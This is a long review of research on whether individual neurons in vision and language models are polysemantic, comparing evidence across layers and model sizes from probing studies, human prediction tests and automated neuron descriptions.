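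Neurons in layer4 scored higher than those in layer3, with a median above layer3's 75th percentile, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. A neuron from layer4 had a 98.7% probability of scoring higher than a randomised one, compared with 94.0% for a neuron from layer3. High-scoring neurons in layer3 tended to respond to textures and simple patterns such as fur and latticework, and those in layer4 to objects and their parts, such as dog faces and car wheels. One layer4 neuron that was split almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage scored higher than another that fired consistently for dog faces.

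This agrees with the report by Elhage and colleagues that mixing rises with depth in InceptionV1, but the index may not measure mixing equally well in both layers. *Q* is higher when clusters correspond to classes, and later layers are more closely tied to classes anyway. Each patch also covers only the area that can influence the neuron. That area is larger in layer4, so patches from layer4 are more likely to show whole objects that CLIP can name. Both effects would raise the scores in layer4 even if its neurons were no more mixed.

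*D* is meant to measure distinct meanings, but it doesn't compare the clusters with each other. If CLIP clearly recognised both clusters as dogs, *D* would be high, although the neuron might have only one meaning. The baseline for *S* has a more basic problem, because rotating the data leaves the distances between vectors unchanged. The clusters stay intact, so rotated data should give almost the same *S* as the original. Gupta and Kumar nevertheless report that *S* alone perfectly separates real neurons in layer4 from randomised ones, which the procedure they describe doesn't explain.

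The rankings of individual neurons are also unstable. The ranking based on 40 patches correlated at only 0.42 with the one based on 50. Replacing the text part of CLIP with another version gave *D* scores that correlated with the originals at about 0.21. Averages over thousands of neurons can still be informative when individual scores are noisy, but only if the errors don't favour one layer.

The researchers also tested ten high-scoring neurons from layer4 by replacing the patch of a picture that activated each neuron most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, while one from the neuron's other cluster lowered it significantly, so the clusters differ in their effect on the neuron. But a neuron with two meanings should respond strongly to patches from both clusters, since both come from its top 50. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that these neurons are polysemantic.

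The study covers two adjacent groups of layers in one network and provides no information about the network's first half. The pictures came from Tiny ImageNet and had to be enlarged from 64 pixels wide to 224. Like most methods based on top examples, the study's method also misses meanings that appear only at moderate activations.

### Why late neurons can be both selective and mixed

Class selectivity, which seems to indicate cleaner neurons, rises with depth, and so does the polysemanticity index, which seems to indicate more mixed ones. Both can rise together because a neuron can respond to very few classes that are unrelated to each other.

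A polysemantic neuron can have higher class selectivity than a monosemantic one. Suppose an early neuron detects only green, while a late neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The early neuron is monosemantic, but most classes include some green, so its class selectivity is low, as a curve detector's would be. The late neuron has high selectivity despite being polysemantic, because it responds to very few classes.

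If *Network Dissection* scored green poorly, it would probably rank the early and late neurons the same way as class selectivity does. Otherwise, it would probably label each as a detector of one concept. The polysemanticity index would correctly classify the late neuron as mixed because the neuron's top patches form two easily named clusters that match class labels. But it might misclassify the early neuron, a clean colour detector, as polysemantic if the greenest patches show frogs and lettuce and CLIP puts them in separate clusters.

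Features therefore become more closely related to classes with depth, which raises selectivity regardless of how many features each neuron has. Evidence that the number of features per neuron also rises with depth is much weaker. It consists of the index for two groups of layers in ResNet-50 and observations from examining InceptionV1 by hand.

### Wider layers and larger architectures

Bau and colleagues tripled the number of neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768. The layer then matched many more concepts, while accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. Widening the layer further to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that detecting more wouldn't help it recognise scenes. Zhou and colleagues later tripled the width of every convolutional layer except the first,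 and the number of distinct concepts rose in all the widened layers.

This result is consistent with the idea that neurons are mixed because there are too few of them, but it could also mean that the wider layers just had more neurons, which were equally mixed. A layer with three times as many neurons has three times as many chances to match a label. Even if the proportion of clean neurons stayed the same, the number of distinct concepts would rise until most of the concepts the network uses had a match, then level off, as it did beyond 768 neurons. The researchers also removed AlexNet's fully connected layers from the wide networks, so width wasn't the only change.

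Differences in layer width also make it hard to compare architectures. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 matched the most distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper networks are more interpretable. But ResNet-152 has 2,048 neurons in that layer, compared with 512 in VGG16 and 256 in AlexNet. Morcos and colleagues raised this objection to the original study: if a fixed proportion of neurons match concepts, networks with more neurons will have more matches.

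Dividing by the number of neurons moves VGG16 to first place, but this measure has the opposite bias, against wide layers. Several neurons in a wide layer may detect the same concept, which counts only once, so the ratio can fall even if every neuron has only one meaning. A fair comparison would need the share of neurons with one meaning, which neither measure provides.

Average class selectivity is also weak evidence of how polysemanticity varies between models. Leavitt and Morcos report averages of 0.35 for VGG16 and 0.22 for ResNet20, both trained on CIFAR-10. VGG16 is wider, with up to 512 neurons per layer compared with 64 in ResNet20, but ResNet20 also has skip connections, and class selectivity is a poor measure of polysemanticity. The third network, ResNet18, averaged 0.35 on 200 classes instead of ten, so its score is hard to compare with the other two.

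### How well people predict neurons in nine models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, avoided the problem of counting by testing a similar number of neurons from every model. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, then decided which of two new pictures activated it more. The neuron's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%. In another version, the 18 examples were artificial images optimised to produce very high or low activations.

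The nine models differ in several ways:

| Comparison | Models |
|---|---|
| Size and architecture | GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters), ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B (89 million parameters), ViT-B (a transformer for images) |
| Width | ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on about 1 million pictures, and versions of both trained with the CLIP method on 400 million |
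| Resistance to misleading inputs | ResNet-50 and a version trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to pictures |

The researchers chose 84 neurons from each model by picking a layer at random and then a neuron from it, so that the wide later layers wouldn't dominate the sample. They collected answers from 30 people for each neuron and type of example. In total, they recorded more than 130,000 responses on 767 neurons, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

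With real pictures as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. No model scored higher than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest model, while ConvNeXt and ViT scored slightly lower. Models that classified more accurately or made more humanlike decisions were no easier to predict. The researchers conclude that larger models, wider layers or more data don't make individual neurons easier to understand.

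The study could have missed small effects because its sample size was chosen to detect differences of about 10 percentage points between models, which the researchers considered the smallest that would matter in practice. They tested about 1% of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons because testing all of them would have cost around $25,000. They published the responses so that others could develop automatic measures that agree with human judgement.

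Zimmermann and colleagues found that artificial images were less helpful than real pictures for every model they tested this way, and that scores tended to be lower for more accurate models. This could mean that newer networks are harder to understand, but it could also reflect the technique for making the images, which was developed mainly on GoogLeNet. They adjusted its settings separately for each neuron to make the comparison fairer. They left out both transformers because they considered the available methods for them unsound. The ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading inputs did significantly better than every other model tested this way except GoogLeNet.

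A neuron can also be predictable without having a single meaning. Suppose half of the pictures that most strongly activate a neuron show cats and half show cars. Nine examples will nearly always include both, so people can match a new picture of a car to the cars they have seen. This polysemantic neuron could get a perfect score, while a neuron with only one feature could get a low score if that feature is hard to see. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) distinguishes "clarity", which is how easily people can recognise a common theme in a neuron's examples, from "polysemanticity", which is whether the examples contain several distinct meanings. The finding that scale doesn't help people predict neurons therefore leaves open whether scale changes how many features each neuron has.

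The 80% figure also applies only to extreme activations. Both the examples and the new pictures came from about the 200 images that activated each unit most strongly and the 200 that activated it most weakly, out of more than a million in the ImageNet training set. A repeat of the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version used the same examples but less extreme new pictures. Performance dropped sharply as soon as the new pictures came from the 99th percentile of activations, and with artificial images as examples it was close to chance. Neurons that people predicted well in the easy version were not reliably predictable in the harder ones.

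Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair because pictures that activate a neuron more weakly might reflect a different kind of behaviour. They rejected this because activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. But a neuron that responds to several features can also have this distribution if the activation ranges overlap. The ResNet-50 neuron that fires strongly for skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals could be an example. People may therefore have failed because the neurons respond to several features, or because a weaker instance of the same feature is harder to recognise.

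In most of the nine models, a layer's relative depth had little effect on how easy its neurons were to predict, although some neurons were much easier to predict than others. This result does not agree well with the higher share of nameable neurons that Bau and colleagues found in the later layers of AlexNet, but the two tests differ. A participant can match two pictures by a texture without having a word for it, so early neurons aren't at the same disadvantage as in a naming test.

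The two CLIP models were exceptions, with neurons in later layers clearly easier to predict. The same architectures trained on ImageNet showed a much weaker trend. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make late layers easier to understand and early layers harder, leaving the average about the same. But the CLIP models also learned from captions instead of class labels, so the cause could be the training task rather than the amount of data.

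## Sparse probes and weight statistics in language models

In language models, early layers seem to contain the most polysemantic neurons, while the neurons that look most specific to a single feature tend to appear in the middle layers. The sparse probing study by Gurnee and colleagues is the main source for both claims, and it also found that single neurons match some features better in larger models. The evidence for polysemanticity in early layers is strong for features that are short word sequences, but much weaker for the average early-layer neuron, because a probe only finds neurons that match a feature someone chose in advance.

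### Seven models and a hundred features

Gurnee and colleagues studied seven models from the Pythia family. The research group EleutherAI trained all of them on the same text, in the same order and for the same number of steps, so differences between them can't come from the training data.

| Pythia model | Layers | Neurons per MLP layer | MLP neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
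| 160M | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| 410M | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| 1B | 16 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

The family also makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of width from that of the number of layers. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, but the 1.4B model's layers are twice as wide. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width but different numbers of layers. But the study reports its results by total size and does not compare these pairs.

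The researchers tested over 100 features in ten groups: the language of a text, the programming language of a source file, the source of a document, parts of speech, grammatical relations, word forms such as tense, plain-text properties such as capital letters, compound words, elements of LaTeX documents, and facts about people such as their occupation. For each feature and layer, they kept the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. They then repeatedly trained a linear classifier on the activations and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, reducing the number of neurons *k* in steps from 256 to 1. If the classifier's score barely falls as *k* drops to 1, a single neuron carries most of the information about the feature.

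Scores at large *k* are much less informative, because even random neurons contain some information about most features. Across models and features, one well-chosen neuron had an average F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for a random one. With eight neurons, the averages were about 0.89 and 0.76. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which uses neurons to detect false answers, found the same in newer models. On one of its two datasets, selected neurons outperformed random ones from the same layers only up to 64 neurons in a Mistral model and 128 in a Llama model.

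### Three neurons for "social security"

Pythia's tokenizer splits "social security" into two tokens, although the phrase means something that neither word means alone. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect 21 such phrases. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with its second word after a different word. A neuron that detected only "social" or only "security" would therefore do badly at identifying the phrase.

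Many individual neurons passed this test almost perfectly but turned out to be highly polysemantic when the researchers ran them on a wider range of text. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70M model (layers count from 0) fires for "prime factors", but also for "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words starting with "Schönhe". The probe's test set didn't reveal these other meanings because it contained only passages with "prime", "factors" or both.

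The researchers found three neurons in the same layer that respond to "social security" and mostly ignore other phrases containing just one of the words. Each neuron also fires for many unrelated inputs, sometimes more strongly than for "social security". But the sum of the three activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed.

For example, suppose each of the three neurons has an activation of 2 for "social security" and 3 for thousands of other phrases. If no other phrase activates more than one of the three, their activations sum to 6 for "social security" and at most 3 for anything else. A later layer can then detect the phrase by applying a threshold between 3 and 6 to the sum, although no threshold on a single neuron would work.

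Such a scheme could let a layer represent far more phrases than it has neurons. The 8,192 neurons in a layer of Pythia 1B can form about 11 million groups of three such that no two groups share more than one neuron. Each neuron would then belong to about 4,000 groups. This estimate ignores the difficulty of making one neuron recognise 4,000 phrases.

The scheme depends on phrases being mutually exclusive, which they are because only one word sequence of a given length can end at each position in a text. If three unrelated phrases could be present at once, each might activate a different one of the three neurons, and the sum would be 9 even without "social security". Independent features do occasionally occur together, even when they are rare.

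A phrase is also either present or absent. A neuron can detect "social security" from the current token and the one before it, which leaves a clear gap between its activations with and without the phrase. Whether a text is in French is often less clear, since a model may have to add up many small clues. Gurnee and colleagues argue that such a feature behaves more like a continuous quantity, so interference from other features does more damage.

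### Composition, rotation and the number of features

If a probe fails with one neuron but succeeds with three, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of features that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, whom a model could represent with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A probe for the whole description would need all three neurons, although none is polysemantic. The "social security" neurons are unlikely to be a case of this because they fire for many phrases with nothing obvious in common.

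The features could also just be rotated relative to the neurons. To test this, the researchers compared the 50 best neurons for each phrase with the 50 best of a set of random combinations of neurons, in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B. The neurons predicted the phrases better. An arbitrary rotation would have removed this advantage, so the features are at least partly aligned with the neurons.

The study tested 21 phrases in layers with thousands of neurons, so it did not directly show that features outnumber neurons. The researchers infer this from how much language models know. GPT-3, for example, has about 5 million neurons and probably knows of more people than that, and recognising a name usually requires combining several tokens. The inference is plausible, but the features could also be spread over many layers.

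Shi and colleagues rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about a feature. Showing that the network uses a feature requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues report interventions only on other types of neuron, so we don't know how much Pythia relies on its "social security" neurons.

### Large weights and negative biases

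Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights, which does not require choosing features. They argue that large input weights combined with a strongly negative bias indicate superposition. The bias is a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum before the nonlinearity.

The argument starts from a simple construction. Take *n* features, only one of which is ever present, and store them in two dimensions as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius α. Then give each feature a ReLU neuron whose input weights point towards the feature's position, also with length α. When a feature is present, its own neuron receives α² and the neighbouring neurons receive α² cos(2π/*n*). For the right neuron to output 1 and all others 0, the weights and the bias *b* must satisfy

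α²(1 − cos(2π/*n*)) = 1 and *b* = −α² cos(2π/*n*)

As *n* grows, the points move closer together and the cosine approaches 1. The weights then have to be larger to keep neighbours apart, and the bias has to be more negative to cancel what the neighbours receive:

| Features in two dimensions | Length of input weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | −19 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

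The researchers multiplied the length of the input weights by the bias for every MLP neuron in all seven models. The early layers stood out for having the large weights and negative biases that the construction predicts. They conclude that roughly the first quarter of MLP layers has substantially more superposition than the rest. In the 6.9B model, that would be the first eight of 32 layers.

However, this is weak evidence about polysemantic neurons because every neuron in the construction is monosemantic. Each feature has its own neuron, and the features are crowded in the two dimensions the neurons read from, which correspond to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the same pattern when there are fewer neurons than features. They also note that something other than superposition could explain the weights.

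One such explanation is that early neurons detect combinations of tokens. A neuron that should fire only when two inputs are both 1 can compute ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), which needs a negative bias even if the neuron detects just one phrase. Weights can also vary with depth because layers do different jobs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. In early-middle layers, most neurons strengthen the direction they detect, while neurons in later layers tend more towards weakening it. The researchers attribute this to how models recall facts, without reference to superposition.

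Researchers cannot repeat the original measurement directly on most newer models. In the MLP layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, each neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a nonlinearity, and neither sum has a bias.

### Neurons for French and Go code

Gurnee and colleagues expected properties of whole passages, such as language, to have dedicated neurons. These features matter for predicting almost every token, so interference would harm many predictions. The features also lack the sharp boundaries that make phrases easy to superpose. The researchers averaged each neuron's activations over a passage, trained probes on the averages, and then checked the best neurons token by token.

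"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports neurons that fire almost only in French text, Go code, or US patent documents. For example, neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B fires on the word "return" only in Go, although many other programming languages use it. Such context neurons were most common in the middle layers.

These neurons look monosemantic, but the researchers stress that this is extremely hard to prove. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire on comments within code. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that a random sample of text would hardly ever contain it. This is a particular problem for the language probes because all their passages came from European Parliament proceedings.

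The contrast between early and middle layers is also less direct than it seems, because the mixed neurons came from a search for phrases and the clean ones from a search for contexts. In both cases, the probes picked out the neurons that best matched a chosen feature. A few clean French or Go neurons in the middle of a model are therefore weak evidence about the thousands of other neurons in the same layers, which may be just as mixed as the early ones. A fair comparison would need a random sample of neurons from each layer.

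To test whether the models use their context neurons, the researchers set individual neurons to zero and measured the loss, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. In the 70M model, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and left other languages almost unaffected. In the 6.9B model, zeroing one context neuron raised the loss in its context by only 0.2%. The context neurons shown for the 6.9B model detect types of document, so the two figures may concern different features.

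The larger model's neuron may be just as monosemantic despite its smaller effect. The effect was 40 times smaller, but the 6.9B model has 43 times as many neurons, so each contributes less on average. Other neurons may also carry the same information. If ten neurons all fired only for French, each would be monosemantic, but removing one might make hardly any difference.

A neuron can be highly selective for a feature and still have little effect on a model's loss. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) tracked a German neuron in Pythia 70M across copies of the model saved during training. The neuron distinguished German from English with an F1 of 0.9 by the 13th copy and 0.97 by the 30th. Replacing its activation with its average on English text raised the loss on German by only 0.4% at the 20th copy, but by over 10% by the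 100th. Most of this increase came after the neuron was highly selective, as later neurons gradually came to depend on it to complete German word sequences. The researchers also found 229 neurons that had an F1 of at least 0.85 for German at some point in training, and removing most of them had no noticeable effect.

Newer models seem to spread information about language over many neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selected 2,972 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose activations in one of seven languages differed clearly from those in the others, though the number depends on the cutoff. Most of the neurons it associated with Chinese also distinguished other languages, especially Japanese, which uses many of the same characters. Whether such a neuron is polysemantic depends on whether "Chinese or Japanese text" counts as one feature.

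### Larger models

On average, Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but this depended on the type of feature:

- **Features that gain a neuron.** Facts about people and some contexts, including programming languages, had a closely matching neuron only in models above a certain size.
- **Features that split.** A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters. A larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet, none of which matches "all capitals" well.
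- **Features that hardly change.** Parts of speech and compound words needed about as many neurons in small models as in large ones.

Other features varied without a clear pattern, and the smallest models had the closest matches for some of the simplest plain-text features. The researchers explain the gains by proposing that models learn features in order of usefulness. Small models already represent parts of speech, and larger ones also learn rarer facts.

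Feature splitting can make a large model look more polysemantic than it is, because a probe for "all capitals" will do worse even if the narrower neurons are less polysemantic.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because the researchers reported the score of each model's best layer on the test data. The 70M model has six layers, while the 6.9B model has 32, each eight times as wide. As with the widened layers of AlexNet, more candidates tend to produce better matches even if the average neuron is no cleaner. The trend therefore shows that larger models contain better neurons for some features, but not that a smaller share of their neurons is polysemantic.

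The results for compound words are a problem for the simplest version of the shortage explanation. If early neurons are polysemantic because there are too few of them, we might expect a model with eight times as many neurons per layer to give common phrases their own neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found no such shift. There may be so many useful phrases that even 16,384 neurons per layer make little difference, or a larger model may use the extra neurons for phrases the smaller one ignored.

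### Tests in other model families

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) repeated the phrase experiment on a much larger scale, with 1,500 two-word phrases and newer models. For each phrase, they chose the best single neuron in the first six layers and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. They did the same for transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a few active units from a much larger set. The table gives the results. Accuracy is measured as AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random passage with the phrase above a random one without it.

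| Model | Units | AUC with one unit, by layer | Top example contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | neurons | 0.85–0.89 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | transcoder | 0.96–0.99 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | neurons | 0.95–0.96 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | transcoder | 0.98–0.99 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | neurons in experts | 0.87–0.96 | 20.1% |

As in Pythia, single neurons could distinguish the phrases quite well, but almost none responded most strongly to the phrase itself. Early neurons in Gemma and Qwen therefore don't seem to be dedicated phrase detectors either. However, the match rate reflects more than mixing. Another transcoder for Qwen had a similar AUC but matched only 2.6% of the phrases, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on how the units were trained.

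Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model with 128 small blocks of neurons per layer, eight of which process each token. It has about 90,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. The much higher match rate fits with the prediction by Elhage and colleagues that mixture-of-experts models have less superposition, and with the idea that early neurons are mixed because there are too few of them. But the two models belong to different generations, so the number of neurons may not be the only cause.

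Shabalin and Piotrowski also used the transcoders to compare layers, by counting transcoder units whose input and output weights closely matched those of a single neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, these units accounted for almost none of the transcoder's activity in early layers but over half of it from the middle of the model onwards. Early neurons may be more polysemantic and therefore less useful to copy, but the researchers note that the result in early layers also depends on how the transcoder's training starts. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, these units' share of activity rose from 58% in the 1B model to 83% in the 27B model. This rise is hard to interpret as a change in the neurons, because the transcoders were all the same size while the number of neurons per layer tripled.

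*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features each layer of Pythia 70M represents, giving less weight to features that are rarely active. The estimate was highest in MLP layer 1, where Gurnee and colleagues found the "prime factors" neuron. It then fell in the middle layers, rose again and fell at the end. This supports heavy superposition in early layers, but not a simple division between the first quarter of the layers and the rest.

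The clearest evidence against polysemantic early layers comes from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023). They studied Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and found many neurons in the first half of the layers that respond to very few tokens. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it fired almost every time one of up to five tokens appeared and almost never otherwise. The tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "school", "Schools" and "schooling". The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, more than the smaller models, and they saw similar trends for sequences of two and three tokens.

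Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers process a limited number of surface patterns and can have neurons dedicated to some of them, while later layers represent too many subtle meanings for that. This is almost the opposite of the argument about phrases, but both findings can be true. The 5,351 neurons are only about 0.2% of the 2.4 million in the largest model, so an early layer could contain a few highly monosemantic neurons for common words and many polysemantic ones for phrases.

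Many neurons in OPT's early layers never fired on a varied sample of more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the 66B model, over 70% were inactive. If those neurons are unused, the layers have plenty of spare capacity, and a shortage of neurons can't explain any polysemanticity in the rest. But they might detect patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

The location of context neurons also varies between studies. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) looked for language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1 across 21 languages and found most of them in layers 17–28, with a peak close to the output. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) found neurons selective for personality traits, such as agreeableness, mainly in layers 6–11 and 16–19 of Llama 3. Neither study established that these neurons respond to nothing else, so the results show where a model distinguishes languages or traits more than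 where its neurons are monosemantic.

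## Written descriptions of language model neurons, by layer and by model size

Probes show little about the average neuron, because they start from a chosen feature. Researchers can instead start from a neuron and describe the text that activates it most strongly. In the first layers of a language model, these descriptions are mostly of particular words, while in later layers they are more often of topics. Descriptions tend to predict a neuron's activations well in the first layers, but how well they do so in later layers varies between models. OpenAI found that descriptions predict activations less well in larger models. This could mean that larger models have more polysemantic neurons, or that their neurons respond to things that are harder to describe.

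### Patterns found by hand

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled neurons at random from every layer, which the probing studies had not done. They took ten from each of the 16 MLP layers of a language model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they searched the training data for the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most strongly. A graduate student in language processing then listed every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25 and labelled it as shallow, such as a recurring word, or semantic, such as a recurring topic.

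The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1–9, and semantic patterns dominated layers 10–16. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", while one in the last layer responded to passages about TV shows, though the passages had no particular word in common. In a second test, which did not depend on human labels, the researchers deleted the last token from the top examples of 1,600 neurons and measured how much each neuron's activation changed. Activations changed less in the upper layers, as one would expect if those neurons depend less on a single word.

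The patterns counted for one neuron may be related, so an average of 3.6 patterns does not mean that a neuron has 3.6 unrelated features. For neuron 895 in layer 5, 21 of the 25 examples ended with "press". Four concerned the news media, and three of those also ended with "press". The student counted two patterns, but the neuron may detect the word "press" whether it refers to journalists or to pushing a button. Ait Hou and Hwa studied the same ambiguity with words like "bank".

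The count could also be too low, because 25 examples are a tiny part of what a neuron responds to. A typical input activated 10–50% of the neurons in a layer, so the average neuron fired on at least a tenth of inputs, or about 10 million activations in a training set of over 100 million tokens. Geva and colleagues also report the number of patterns only as an average over all layers, so their study shows that the type of pattern changes with depth, but not whether the number does.

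### Explanation scores in GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to describe neurons, which let them cover all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the explanation. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a successful example, in which GPT-4 explained a layer 5 neuron as responding to citations and the real activations confirmed this.

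The explanations scored 0.15 on average, and an explanation with that score accounts for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that even many explanations scoring above 0.8 were inaccurate.

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data, reports that scores fell with depth. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes on the study, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. That is slightly below the overall average, although layer 10 is only about a fifth of the way through the model's 48 layers. If scores had fallen evenly from the first layer to the last, layer 10 would have scored well above average. Most of the fall must therefore come in roughly the first ten layers, unless scores recover later.

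The researchers also searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could explain better than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation more closely, and repeated these steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. GPT-4 could therefore explain some of what the layer represents, so the neurons' low scores must be due at least partly to the neurons themselves. This fits the idea that features are spread over several neurons. But the comparison favours the directions, because the researchers optimised them for a high score. The layer may also contain many features that GPT-4 could not explain in any direction.

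Scores dropped sharply as the model being explained grew. Using a larger model to write the explanations raised scores, but only slowly. OpenAI also reports higher scores for models trained with different activation functions. One function the researchers tried was designed to make activations sparse, so that few neurons are active at once. These higher scores, along with human ratings of models trained with another activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), suggest that the choice of activation function affects how well features line up with neurons. But a neuron that is inactive on most tokens may also be easier to predict, regardless of how many features it responds to.

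### Why explanations work less well in larger models

One possible reason is that neurons in larger models are more polysemantic, since a short explanation can't cover many unrelated features. If neurons are polysemantic because there are too few of them, the number of features would have to grow faster than the number of neurons for polysemanticity to increase with model size. Gurnee and colleagues found that some features had better matching neurons in larger models, but this doesn't rule out an overall increase, because a few neurons can become more specific to one feature while the average neuron becomes more polysemantic.

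Neurons in larger models may instead respond to single features that are hard to put into words. Voita and colleagues found an extreme example in the OPT models, where some neurons fire only at certain positions in a text, whatever the text is about. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together cover every position. Each has a single function, but its top examples would share no words or topics, so a description of the text would fail. These neurons can't explain the fall in scores, however, because the larger OPT models track position less precisely. A similar explanation would need other hard-to-describe features that are more common in larger models.

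OpenAI suggests that explanations work poorly for larger models because later layers may be harder to explain. This would explain the effect of model size only if the difficulty depends on how many layers come before a neuron rather than on its relative depth, since every model has half of its layers in its second half.

GPT-4 may also have been too weak to explain the neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a better method can produce much higher scores. The researchers, at the lab Transluce, described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the best ones. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 descriptions of every neuron, and a Llama model trained to simulate activations selected the best.

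In each layer, scores clustered around or above 0.5, while in GPT-2 XL they had mostly clustered near 0. On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those by a human expert who could revise each description using the simulator's scores. When the simulator was a larger Llama model with no special training for the task, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The scores therefore depend heavily on the simulator, but even the lower averages are more than twice the average for GPT-2 XL.

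Several other differences also favour the newer study:

- **More top examples.** In the tests used to select descriptions, 20 of the 25 excerpts were top examples, compared with half in OpenAI's study.
- **Two descriptions per neuron.** Llama's neurons can have negative activations, so the researchers described the two extremes separately. One neuron had its highest activations on phrases such as "east coast" and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest. A single description would have had to cover both.
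- **Different text.** The examples came from chatbot conversations and web pages, which may be easier to describe than the text in the earlier study.

Choi and colleagues therefore show that a larger model doesn't necessarily have low explanation scores, but they don't show that its neurons are less polysemantic. Their study covers only one model, so it also can't explain why scores fall with model size. If the same explainer were used for every model, its weakness alone would not produce this trend, because something about the larger models would still have to make their neurons harder to explain. Testing this would require using the newer method on models of several sizes from one family. If scores still fell with size, subtle but describable features would become a less likely explanation, and polysemanticity a more likely one.

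Their other results suggest that a better explainer would help, but only up to a point. The average score of the best description rose with the number of attempts, then levelled off predictably. Fine-tuning the explainer raised that plateau, so part of the limit came from the explainer. But neurons that the human expert described poorly also tended to get poor automated descriptions, which suggests that some neurons are hard to describe by any method based on top examples.

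*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned language models to describe internal features and found that a model described its own features better than other models did, including more capable ones. GPT-4 may therefore have been a poor choice for explaining GPT-2, despite being far more capable.

### Counting the meanings of a neuron

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average description score falls from layer 1 to layer 11, about a third of the way through the model, and then rises. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern with two other explainers. In some layers, including the last two, scores form two separate groups, so the layer's average combines neurons that are easy to describe with others that are hard to describe.

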